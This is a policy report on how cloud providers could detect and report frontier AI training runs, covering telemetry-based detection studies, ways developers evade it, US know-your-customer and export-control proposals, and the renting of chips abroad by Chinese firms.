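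A provider can narrow its estimate of the compute used with the counters built into AI chips, which record how many instructions each chip has executed. Reading them may require the chip maker's own software. Even a more accurate count wouldn't identify the model, the data or the purpose. A company training a model to design proteins could receive the same invoice as one training a model to break into computers.

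The size of a customer's cluster helps indicate whether it is training a frontier model, beyond what total chip-hours show. A customer could use 51.8 million chip-hours by running 1,000 chips for six years, but nobody trains a frontier model that way. An order for tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them suggests a large training run, though a popular chatbot also needs many chips, as Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shows.

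Network traffic helps distinguish training from inference. During training, the chips constantly exchange updates to a shared set of weights, so traffic between machines is heavy and follows a regular pattern. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* finds support in theory, public evidence and simple experiments for the assumption that inference needs considerably less traffic between machines. Traffic to and from the outside world also differs, because a chatbot receives questions and sends answers all day, while a pre-training run has little contact with the internet. Providers already meter both kinds of traffic.

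Power use shows whether the chips are busy, and its pattern over time can help distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power demand peaks at the same moments, which limits how many servers can share a power supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres where operators could safely have connected about 21% more servers to the same supply for inference, but only about 3% more for training.

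### Telling training from other work

President Biden's executive order assumed that cloud providers could spot and report the training runs that mattered. Ansari criticised that assumption in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026). He accepted that reporting by cloud providers was workable, but pointed out that nobody had tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if customers tried to deceive the provider. He made a similar complaint about the software that distinguishes training from other work. The best-known classifiers had reached 95% accuracy, but on jobs that nobody was trying to disguise.

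Two years earlier, Heim and colleagues had also given reasons to doubt the 95% accuracy figure. Researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of machine, and even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggested that providers ask large customers to declare what they are running, compare the answers with the automatic classification, and follow up on any mismatch.

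The first large test against deliberate evasion came two months after Ansari's criticism. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. The jobs included ordinary training, inference, scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers recorded nine readings per second that the chips report anyway, such as power draw, temperature and memory in use. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to detect whether a chip was training a model.

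The method was right 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. It works because training requires extra arithmetic. A model answers a question by making one pass through its weights. Training adds a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the first pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text. A developer can spread out that energy use or hide it among other work, but can't avoid it.

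Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds disguising training to fool their own classifier and retraining it on each new disguise. Each time, they tested it on a kind of disguise it hadn't been trained on, and it averaged 95.2% on these tests. When the evader could first study the classifier's inner workings, the classifier caught only 43 to 87% of the disguised training, depending on the method. Disguises spread across several chips were the easiest to catch, with at least 99.6% detected, because the traffic between the chips revealed them.

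Even with a false-alarm rate of 3%, most of the jobs a provider flags can be something other than training runs. If 20 out of 1,000 large jobs are training runs, a provider checking them all at these rates would flag all 20, or nearly all, along with about 30 other jobs. The rates apply to 30-second stretches of data, so a provider that watches a job for weeks could average out some mistakes, but not those that come from the nature of the job, such as a simulation that always looks like training.

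The experiments also don't cover large-scale training or reinforcement learning, both of which matter at the frontier. The largest machine had eight chips, and Rahman and Tajdari don't include reinforcement learning in their list of kinds of training. Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference, so a classifier that looks for the difference between the two might do worse on it.

A provider can also lose access to the readings. Some large customers rent "bare metal" machines, which don't have the provider's software on them. Heim and colleagues note that the provider then controls only the network, so any chip readings would pass through software the customer runs.

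Sensors on the power cable avoid that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, with ten million measurements a second. They told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on language models that weren't in the classifier's training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the weights. They also tested four ways to disguise training. A classifier trained on three of them detected the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the fourth was a method that changes only a small part of the model and surrounds each update with inference. Detection of that method fell to between 48 and 88% until they added a rule based on the dip.

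The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%. If the same slowdown applied to a run of 10^26 operations, the rental bill would rise from $174 million to between $240 million and $570 million. A company wouldn't pay that much more just to avoid paperwork, though a government might pay it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that needed no examples of training. It learned the patterns that idle time and declared inference produce in a chip's supply current, and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so an operator would have to combine the signals somehow. The method also fails without warning if the customer trains a model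 during the recording that the detector learns from.

A single power meter for the whole building would be cheaper than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector that tracks the regular pattern of training steps in a data centre's total power draw, even when smaller jobs add noise. The study uses power data generated by a mathematical model, so the detector still needs to be shown to work in a real building.

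Ansari's criticism is now partly answered. The signals are clearly enough to recognise training on a few chips, even when somebody is trying to hide it, but the researchers ran these jobs themselves, not on a busy commercial cloud. Detecting training accurately also doesn't make a provider a reliable intermediary. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a provider with close financial ties to a developer has unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, and most of the leading developers' providers have such ties.

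### What one provider misses

A developer can split a run across several providers, or across several accounts with one provider. It can train at one site after another, moving the half-trained weights each time, or at all the sites in parallel, with each site training on its share of the data and exchanging updates with the others. A provider can detect a split among its own accounts fairly easily if it knows who is behind them, but a split across providers is much harder to detect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests monitoring how much data a cluster exchanges with outside addresses, but says this is likely to be difficult unless providers share information. Newer training methods also make parallel splitting more practical because they need far less communication between sites.

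Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026). They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that all of them identify their customers and report large jobs to a central body, using code numbers instead of customer names. They also assume that a developer won't wait more than about 18 months for a model, because a rival would overtake it. Under these assumptions, detection only has to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile.

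To perform 10^26 operations in 18 months at 40% of peak speed, a developer needs about 5,300 H100s. Split evenly among five providers, that is fewer than 1,100 chips at each, and the developer would pay each provider about $23 million a year. Each would see a good customer but hardly an extraordinary one. To notice that the five customers are the same developer, the central body would have to receive reports on customers of that size and match them.

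Heim and colleagues argued that thresholds would deter developers from splitting a training run across providers. If a threshold sits just above today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. That was reasonable in 2024, but most of Anthropic's models in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations without splitting. A developer that needs 1.3 × 10^26 operations can stay below that threshold at each provider by using two.

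Resellers make it harder for a cloud provider to tell how much compute each end customer uses. A reseller with 30 small customers looks like one large customer and may trigger a pointless investigation. If a developer buys through three resellers, it looks like three medium-sized companies to the provider, and each reseller knows only about the compute it sold.

Encryption limits what a provider can read on its own machines. Major clouds now offer confidential computing for a customer's whole operating system, which, as *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) explains, prevents unauthorised access even by the cloud provider. The provider then can't check the data or the code, but it can still see the size of the order, the hours, the electricity and the volume of traffic, so it can estimate operations and probably recognise training. The same hardware could one day let a customer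 prove a fact about a run without revealing anything else, but Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated such methods in real use.

No one outside the developer has a full count of the compute used in a training run. Ansari notes that each provider's billing data cover only its own business, and even the data on who owns the chips are incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a particular owner. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Even if a central body collected perfect reports from every large cloud provider, it would have no records for many of the chips in these last two groups.

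### Privacy, trade secrets and surveillance

Customers have good reasons to dislike providers analysing their usage records. The date and size of a large training run are valuable to competitors such as Google, which already keeps records of Anthropic's chip-hours for billing. A duty to analyse those records would give Google's staff a reason to look at them.

Some measurements can also reveal information about the model itself. Rahman and Tajdari call their power and temperature readings privacy-preserving because they include no part of the model or its data, which is fair for readings taken once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, and they cite earlier work in which attackers used broadly similar physical signals to recover a model's design and even its weights. Recordings from a regulator's probe could therefore help a thief steal the model, so somebody would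 have to guard them almost as closely as the weights.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, for the view that customer checks by cloud providers are incompatible with privacy rules. Foreign customers may worry more about espionage. Heim and colleagues, who favour oversight, point out that the US government used foreign-intelligence powers in 2022 to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and that China legally requires companies to help its intelligence services. European judges have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and a European developer might reasonably choose a cloud provider that doesn't report to the US government.

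Supporters of oversight reply that it can be narrow. Heim and colleagues would apply it only to customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model, which leaves out private individuals and nearly all businesses. European data-protection law mainly protects people, and these customers are large companies. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers keep the detailed records themselves, give governments only totals and anonymised statistics, and report a named customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

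High compute thresholds address most concerns about surveillance, but not those about trade secrets. Only a handful of companies rent 100,000 chips at a time, so if a provider reported that "customer 7" had just started a run of that size, anyone in the industry could guess which company it was. Reporting only a combined total for three customers would still reveal a lot about each one.

High thresholds also make split runs harder to catch. A provider that keeps records only on customers above 14 million chip-hours will not notice a developer that buys three million from each of five companies. To catch that developer, providers would have to report on much smaller customers, most of whom are doing nothing of interest to a regulator. A reporting level around a tenth of the legal threshold would be a sensible compromise between limiting surveillance and preventing evasion. An evader would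 need more than ten suppliers, and anyone who spends less than about $3.5 million would still be left out.

The providers would then need a way to share what they know without revealing confidential business information to each other. Avellar and Grunewald point to American banks, which share warning signs of fraud under a legal scheme created for that purpose. Sharing would be harder for cloud providers, because competition authorities may object if rivals exchange details of their biggest customers.

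Independent auditors could reduce that problem. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, an auditor accredited by the US government could examine a provider's allocation logs and bills. Twice a year, the government would receive a figure in FLOP for each customer above a set size, and competitors would see none of this information. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as moderately effective and fairly intrusive, and the accreditation system doesn't exist yet. A dishonest provider could also alter its logs, so the auditor would need to check them against records the provider doesn't write, such as the electricity bill.

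## What have governments asked cloud providers to do?

Since 2021 the US government has tried several times to make cloud providers identify their customers and report some of them. None of these attempts has created a general duty to do so. Sanctions and some export licences limit whom an American cloud company can serve, but the company doesn't have to tell anyone when a customer trains a large model.

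| Attempt | Who would be bound | Trigger | What they would have to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | US companies that sell IaaS | A foreign person has an account | Verify identity, keep records | Depended on rules that Commerce didn't finish |
| Commerce's proposed rule (2024) | The same companies and, through them, their foreign resellers | A foreign account, or a foreign customer's large training run | Verify identity, report the run | No final rule |
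| California SB 1047 (2024) | Operators of very large clusters | A customer uses enough compute to train a covered model | Identify the customer, keep records, be able to shut it down | Vetoed |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Chip exporters and cloud companies building abroad | Advanced chips go to most countries | Get a licence, or accept limits and reporting | Dropped before it applied |
| Remote Access Security Act | Anyone who gives foreigners remote access to controlled items | Whatever Commerce later specifies | Probably get a licence | Passed the House, in a Senate committee |
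| Cloud Security Act (2026) | Nobody | A provider suspects misuse | Nothing, but it may report | In a House committee |

### An order written for hackers

President Trump's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. He signed it on 19 January, the last full day of his first term, to address hacking rather than AI training. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking American targets from them, and moving on before investigators could get the records. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) links the order to the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which hackers tied to Russia got into US government networks.

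The order had no compute threshold because it was aimed at hackers, who don't need much computing power. The duty would begin when a foreign person opened an account of any size. The provider would record the customer's name, address, national identification number, contact details and source of payment, along with the IP address and time of each login. Commerce could also impose "special measures" requiring providers to refuse or restrict certain accounts. These could target a foreigner who repeatedly used American cloud services for attacks, or a whole country where many people did so.

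The department had 180 days to propose the rules and took three years. Allison and Triolo blame industry pushback for the early part of the delay. By the time the proposal appeared, policy researchers had found another use for the order.

### Borrowing from banks

Banks have to know who their customers are and report suspicious ones, to make money laundering harder. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar scheme for sellers of AI compute. Microsoft had already suggested something like it.

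Their scheme would apply only to customers near the frontier. They suggested starting at the compute used for GPT-4 or Claude 2 and reviewing the threshold regularly. A provider would estimate each customer's total operations from that customer's bills, and get warnings when the total reached, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before a customer crossed it, the provider would have to verify the company, its directors and its owners, and ask in general terms what the compute was for. A customer that hadn't passed the checks by then would lose access.

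Egan and Heim proposed that providers report customers that matched a government list of high-risk signs, such as strong links to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than anyone had used on a model before. They also wanted Commerce to require a licence before a provider could supply compute above the threshold to companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

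They expected the burden to be light because a few customers would be enormous and the many others would come nowhere near the threshold. That was a fair description of 2023, but it is less reliable now that Anthropic has trained frontier models with less than 10^26 operations. A threshold low enough to cover those models also covers more of the ordinary customers.

The history of bank reporting rules is not entirely encouraging. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and most banks ignored them. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, both reporting and evasion rose sharply. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split their deposits to stay below that amount, a practice called "structuring". Congress eventually made structuring a crime, but splitting a training run among several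 cloud providers is still legal.

The comparison with banks is weak in other ways too. A bank can see how much money moved and where it went, while a cloud provider can see much less of what its customers are computing. Banking also has established agencies to police it. The US Treasury's financial-crime unit had a proposed budget of $229 million for 2024, including funding for 350 staff, and 166 such units around the world exchange intelligence. Compute had no equivalent, so Egan and Heim proposed a new office in the Commerce Department.

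Shell companies are a problem for both systems. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would help. But the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025, so a foreign developer that sets up a Delaware company no longer has to list that company's owners in the register.

The most important difference between banks and cloud providers is how much they depend on a single customer. Banking rules are designed for businesses that can risk losing a customer. A large bank loses little when one depositor leaves, but some cloud companies expect most of their future business to come from a single AI developer.

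### The proposed rule of January 2024

On 29 January 2024, Commerce published its proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which combined Trump's order with President Biden's AI order of 2023. Cloud providers would have to check the identity of every foreign customer, including those with free trial accounts, but report AI training only for the largest models.

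Under the first part, each provider would write a "customer identification program". Providers would collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses from all customers, and verify the identities of foreign ones. Commerce left out national identification numbers, which Trump's order had listed, because verifying them would be too burdensome. Providers could design their own checks as long as they reached a "reasonable belief" about the customer's identity, and those with good programs against abuse could apply for an exemption. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers run the same checks.

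The second part would require a provider to report any transaction it knew could let a foreign person train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, and officials could infer it if a provider had deliberately avoided the facts. A provider could still be genuinely unaware if the customer encrypted everything.

According to Welch's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024), which includes an analysis by Tim Fist, cloud providers would have 15 days to report a training run. The report would have to identify the customer and state how much compute the run would use, when it was expected to start and end, and how the customer protected the model's weights. Allison and Triolo say it would also have to include any history of security breaches.

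The scheme would have missed most frontier training because it covered only foreigners. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so their cloud providers wouldn't have reported any of their training runs. Providers would have had to verify the identity of a student in Berlin renting a small web server, but not that of a developer in San Francisco renting 100,000 chips. Covering only foreigners makes sense in a rule aimed at foreign hackers, but less sense in one meant to detect dangerous models.

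The proposal also left a gap in identifying who owns a customer. It defined a beneficial owner as an individual who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25% of it. A Chinese technology company with thousands of shareholders could rent chips through an American subsidiary. The subsidiary is legally a US person, and the parent may have no individual who owns 25% of it. The provider would then have to decide which executive has "substantial control", but an export official wants to know the name of the ultimate parent.

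Foreign subsidiaries of American providers were also exempt. Companies had asked for this in early comments to Commerce in 2021, arguing that Trump's order was about American cloud products. A subsidiary in Singapore that owned its chips and rented them out itself, for example, would apparently have had no duties under the rule.

### The objections

Some of those early commenters thought the effort would fail because competent hackers can get past an identity check. Others warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud providers. Most thought the costs would be substantial. Commerce responded with its flexible programs and exemptions, which addressed the concern about cost better than the one about hackers.

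Fist mostly liked the 2024 version but found its definition of a reportable model circular. The text gave no number of operations, only "at least tens of billions of parameters", and left the technical conditions for Commerce to publish later. A provider can't report a run in advance if it doesn't know which runs count. Biden's order set a stopgap that covered a model only if it was trained with 10^26 operations and on a single-site cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 60,000 H100s falls below that peak, so a developer using one would not have been covered however long it trained.

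He also doubted that identity checks would stop a serious adversary, since anyone who can afford a frontier training run can also buy false documents and set up a few shell companies. Providers often compete directly with their customers, too. A French laboratory might not want to tell Google what kind of model it was training, how it was doing so and when it expected to finish.

French experts had the same worry. According to Allison and Triolo, a report to President Emmanuel Macron warned that the American plans threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Officials in Washington would gain the power to order a hyperscaler to cut off a European company with little explanation.

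Allison and Triolo raise two further problems. Providers know how much compute a customer uses but would have to ask the customer about its safety tests and past breaches, so some of the most useful information would come from the party with the most reason to hide it. The orders' legal basis was also open to challenge. Both rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s law that underlies American sanctions, and some lawyers feared that extending it to cloud accounts could lead to a court ruling that weakened the sanctions too.

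These are reasonable objections to the training reports, but they are weaker against a narrow identity check on very large customers, whom a provider's sales staff have already met. Commerce could have defended the rule more easily if it had started with that check.

Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024, but none came before Biden left office. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the mandate for the training reports. Trump's own 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still have finished the identity checks, but there is no sign that it did. In January 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, drafted a U.S. House bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). It would have ordered the department to write identity rules within 180 days, which suggests that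 none existed yet.

### California's cluster clause

SB 1047 was better targeted. It would have applied to anyone operating a cluster with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, the same size that triggered a report under Biden's order. The operator's duty would have begun when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", initially defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute.

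The operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. It would have had to keep records for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request, but would not have had to send routine reports. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down everything it was running for that customer.

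The clause covered American customers, so Microsoft would have had to run these checks on OpenAI. Operators could also have used their invoices to apply the cost test, since a customer that had spent well under $100 million with an operator couldn't have trained a covered model there, whatever number format it used. But as with Biden's cluster threshold, a developer could have avoided the clause by renting two medium-sized clusters.

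When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected to regulating models by their size and cost, not specifically to the clause on computing clusters. Legislators still left that clause out of SB 53 a year later. They kept the developer's duties but removed the role of cluster operators, the only party that could have checked the developer's figures.

### Why renting a chip isn't exporting it

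Several of these efforts began with a gap in export law. American export controls apply when a controlled item leaves the country, moves between foreign countries, or changes hands within one. They also cover the release of technical know-how to foreigners. None of this happens when a company in Shenzhen rents an H100 chip in Virginia. The customer sends instructions and receives results, but doesn't learn how to make the chip, which stays in Virginia and still belongs to the American company.

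The Bureau of Industry and Security has taken the view since at least 2009 that cloud services are not exports. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a note on a trade-law blog, confirms that the bureau still held this view when the House voted on the subject in January 2026. A Chinese developer that couldn't legally buy 10,000 H100s could therefore rent them.

One exception is that Americans may not knowingly help Chinese military intelligence. In May 2025 the bureau warned that supplying compute to train a model for such a user could need a licence. But the provider has to know about that use, and ordinary commercial customers in China aren't covered.

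The finished model weights are valuable, and they do eventually cross the border. The Biden administration tried to control them with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also extended chip licensing worldwide, with exemptions for 18 close allies and strict limits for most other countries.

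The export rules affected cloud providers because they build data centres abroad. A large provider could get general approval to ship chips without separate licences if it met security standards, reported regularly, and kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries. It could place no more than 7% in any one country outside that group, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. A provider with computing power equivalent to 2 million H100 chips could therefore place 500,000 outside the allied countries, but only 140,000 of those in a single country such as India.

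For buyers without such approval, the rule capped most countries at a combined TPP of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. That many chips can perform 10^26 operations in about two months. A company that obtained them all could therefore still have completed a frontier training run, but the cap would have made it hard for a country to host several such runs.

Critics complained that the rule treated friendly countries as suspects and would push them towards Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration agreed. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

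### The Remote Access Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control "remote access" as well as exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. Remote access means a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. Before restricting such use, Commerce would have to determine that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

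The bill contains no compute threshold or reporting form. It would let Commerce write rules, require licences and punish violations, and would leave the department to decide how much cloud business to regulate. The bill also isn't limited to AI chips or to China, so in principle Commerce could restrict a Canadian company's access to controlled software on a server in Ohio. Lawmakers presumably don't intend that. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules, but it wouldn't need their approval.

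The bill covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", and several of its provisions also apply to whoever provides the access. A provider could therefore face civil penalties for careless checks, though the bill would not change the standard for criminal guilt. This would give cloud companies a strong reason to identify their customers, even though the bill does not mention customer identification.

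The House passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it expired in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the current bill 51 to 0, two days after its introduction in April 2025, according to the legislative tracker Open States. The full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where Policy Soup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still lists it. Senator David McCormick's companion bill went to the same committee in December 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*.

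Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access. They argued that the United States permanently loses track of chips that China buys, whereas an American company can see how much a rented chip is used and turn it off. A ban would send Chinese customers to foreign clouds and encourage China to build its own. This argument is persuasive for customers that need compute every day to run a service, but less so for training, because a developer that rents a cluster for two months keeps the weights after the provider closes the account. The bill would allow a middle course, since Commerce could limit the licence requirement to very large orders.

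The Commerce Department issued its own rule in November 2026, without waiting for the Senate, to restrict China's remote access to advanced compute. Kurland (2026) discusses the rule in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*.

### A bill that lets providers talk

Gottheimer's January draft would have required providers to verify foreign customers and notify the intelligence agencies of any with links to certain Chinese or other listed entities. In June, he and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced a much milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let providers "voluntarily report suspected misuse" to the Commerce Department, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

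They need permission because of the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law. It generally bars companies that store or process data for the public from giving a customer's files or account records to the government without legal process. The law has exceptions, such as for emergencies that threaten someone's life, but a provider that merely suspects a customer of being a front for a Chinese military laboratory may not qualify for one. The new bill would add an exception for such cases.

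Descriptions of the bill conflict. Moolenaar said in the same press release that it "will require" cloud companies to verify their users, and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reports that it would impose know-your-customer rules. That account closely matches the title of the January draft. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) supports the milder reading. The bill's formal title refers only to "exceptions for notifications", and the main provisions it amends are the privacy law's lists of permitted disclosures. The House sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on 30 June.

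The idea isn't new. Trump's order of 2021 had asked officials to recommend legal protection for providers that share information with the government.

### Duty or permission?

The Cloud Security Act removes a legal obstacle to reporting suspicious customers, but providers still have a commercial reason to stay silent. For example, a customer renting 24,000 H100s at $2.50 each per hour would bring in $1.44 million a day. Suppose an engineer notices that the customer's logins come from an unexpected country and that its owners are hard to trace. The provider might lose the customer and gain a reputation for informing on clients if it reports this, while saying nothing would keep the revenue and break no reporting rule. Some companies would report anyway, out of patriotism or fear of a scandal, but those most in need of revenue would be the least likely to.

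A provider can also avoid the dilemma by not asking who its customers are. The press release describes no duty to find out, and a provider that hasn't asked will have few suspicions to pass on.

Providers need less courage to report when the law requires it. If every cloud company has to send the same form, none of them loses business to a domestic rival by sending it, and sales staff can tell customers that the government requires it. But the duty has to be enforced with penalties large enough to matter to a cloud company. The $500,000 fine that frightened American banks in 1985 would cover a little over eight hours' rent on those 24,000 chips.

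To put rough numbers on it, suppose the customer will pay $130 million over 90 days and the provider keeps a fifth of that, $26 million, as profit. If the provider thinks it has a one in four chance of being caught, a purely financial calculation favours silence unless the penalty exceeds:

$26 million ÷ 0.25 = $104 million

The figure would be even higher for a company that also owns shares in the customer. Companies would fear losing the right to buy advanced chips more than most fines, and officials already control that right.

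Mandatory reporting has its own drawback, because companies that fear punishment report too much. American banks filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, far more than investigators could read closely. A compute scheme limited to very large customers would produce far fewer reports. The 2024 proposal, which called for checks on every foreign account, would have generated a lot of paperwork about customers who were only renting web servers.

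Mandatory and voluntary reporting suit different kinds of information. Providers can record a customer's identity, ultimate parent and chip-hours without making a judgment about the customer, so governments can require this information and auditors can check it. An engineer's suspicion about an account is harder to require or standardize, so a protected voluntary channel is a sensible place to report it. The Cloud Security Act would work much better as an addition to mandatory identity checks than as a replacement for them.

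### Rules outside the United States

India has rules that are closer to know-your-customer requirements for cloud providers than anything the United States has enacted. Since 2022 its computer-emergency agency, CERT-In, has required data centres and cloud providers to record each customer's validated name and address, assigned internet addresses, ownership and reason for hiring the service. Providers must keep these records for five years after the customer leaves. The rules, like Trump's order, address cybercrime, so they have no compute threshold and don't require providers to report when a customer starts a training run.

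Chinese cloud companies also verify their customers' identities, under real-name rules that apply across much of the country's internet and serve political control as much as security. The EU's AI Act doesn't require cloud providers to confirm a developer's compute count.

Allison and Triolo suggest that developers notify their own governments of large training runs and that governments share selected details, which might suit Europe better than reports to Washington. The cloud provider would only confirm that its customer had sent a notification. This would keep a French laboratory's plans out of American files, but the provider would still need to recognise when a run was large enough to ask about. China would be difficult to include, and an agreement without it would leave out the second-largest AI industry.

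Egan and Heim wanted the United States to begin with diplomacy too, but they noted a more coercive option. Foreign data centres need American-designed chips, and the United States can withhold them from countries and companies that won't check their customers. A cloud company in Malaysia may otherwise have no reason to obey an American identity rule, but it would risk losing its supply of chips if it refused.

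## How does the US rule of November 2026 on remote access work?

On 19 November 2026 the US government began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Before that, a Chinese developer that couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in a third country without anyone breaking American law.

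### Chips in Jakarta, Sydney and Thailand

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to 2,300 Nvidia chips in Jakarta. The chips were Blackwells, the generation after the H100, and Nvidia may not sell them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports on the Wall Street Journal investigation that traced them. Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, sold the chips in 32 racks for about $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which bought them once it had INF Tech as a customer. Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist, owns one-third of Aivres's parent, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Lawyers still considered the arrangement legal because the chips stayed in Indonesia and belonged to Indosat.

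Tencent, the Chinese internet company, reportedly rents on a larger scale through Datasection, a Japanese cloud company. The Financial Times, quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips*, reported contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for a significant part of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips. Lee and Chen report in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* that Datasection has ordered 10,000 of its chips for a cluster in Sydney.

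Datasection doesn't deal with Tencent directly. *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (w.media) reports that almost all of Datasection's AI revenue in the year to March 2026, 30.5 billion yen, came through a Tokyo intermediary called NauNau Japan. Datasection describes the customer behind NauNau only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. When Barron's asked Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, whether that was Tencent, he replied "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*.

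Nscale, a small British cloud company that depends heavily on Anthropic's business, also has Chinese customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 1 December, which put Nscale's leases with Chinese companies at about $3 billion. Under one lease, Tencent will use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained a model on a GB300 cluster in Thailand. Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese article on the growing risks of renting computing power in Southeast Asia, reports that many Chinese companies "train abroad, run at home", doing the heavy training in foreign data centres and answering users' questions on weaker chips in China. Renting this way was illegal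 only in some cases, such as when the customer was on a US blacklist or hid behind a shell company.

Most details about individual deals come from unnamed sources in newspapers. There is little doubt that the practice exists, since Chinese executives have complained openly about losing remote access.

### Section 744.24

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the new control, section 744.24 of the US export regulations. It is an interim final rule, which means it takes effect immediately but is still open to public comment, in this case until 19 January 2027.

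A company needs a licence to export covered chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it has "knowledge" that the destination data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to certain companies (TPP is the export-control measure of chip capacity). These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. There are more than 20 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. The rule covers data centres in countries such as Norway and Japan as well as Malaysia.

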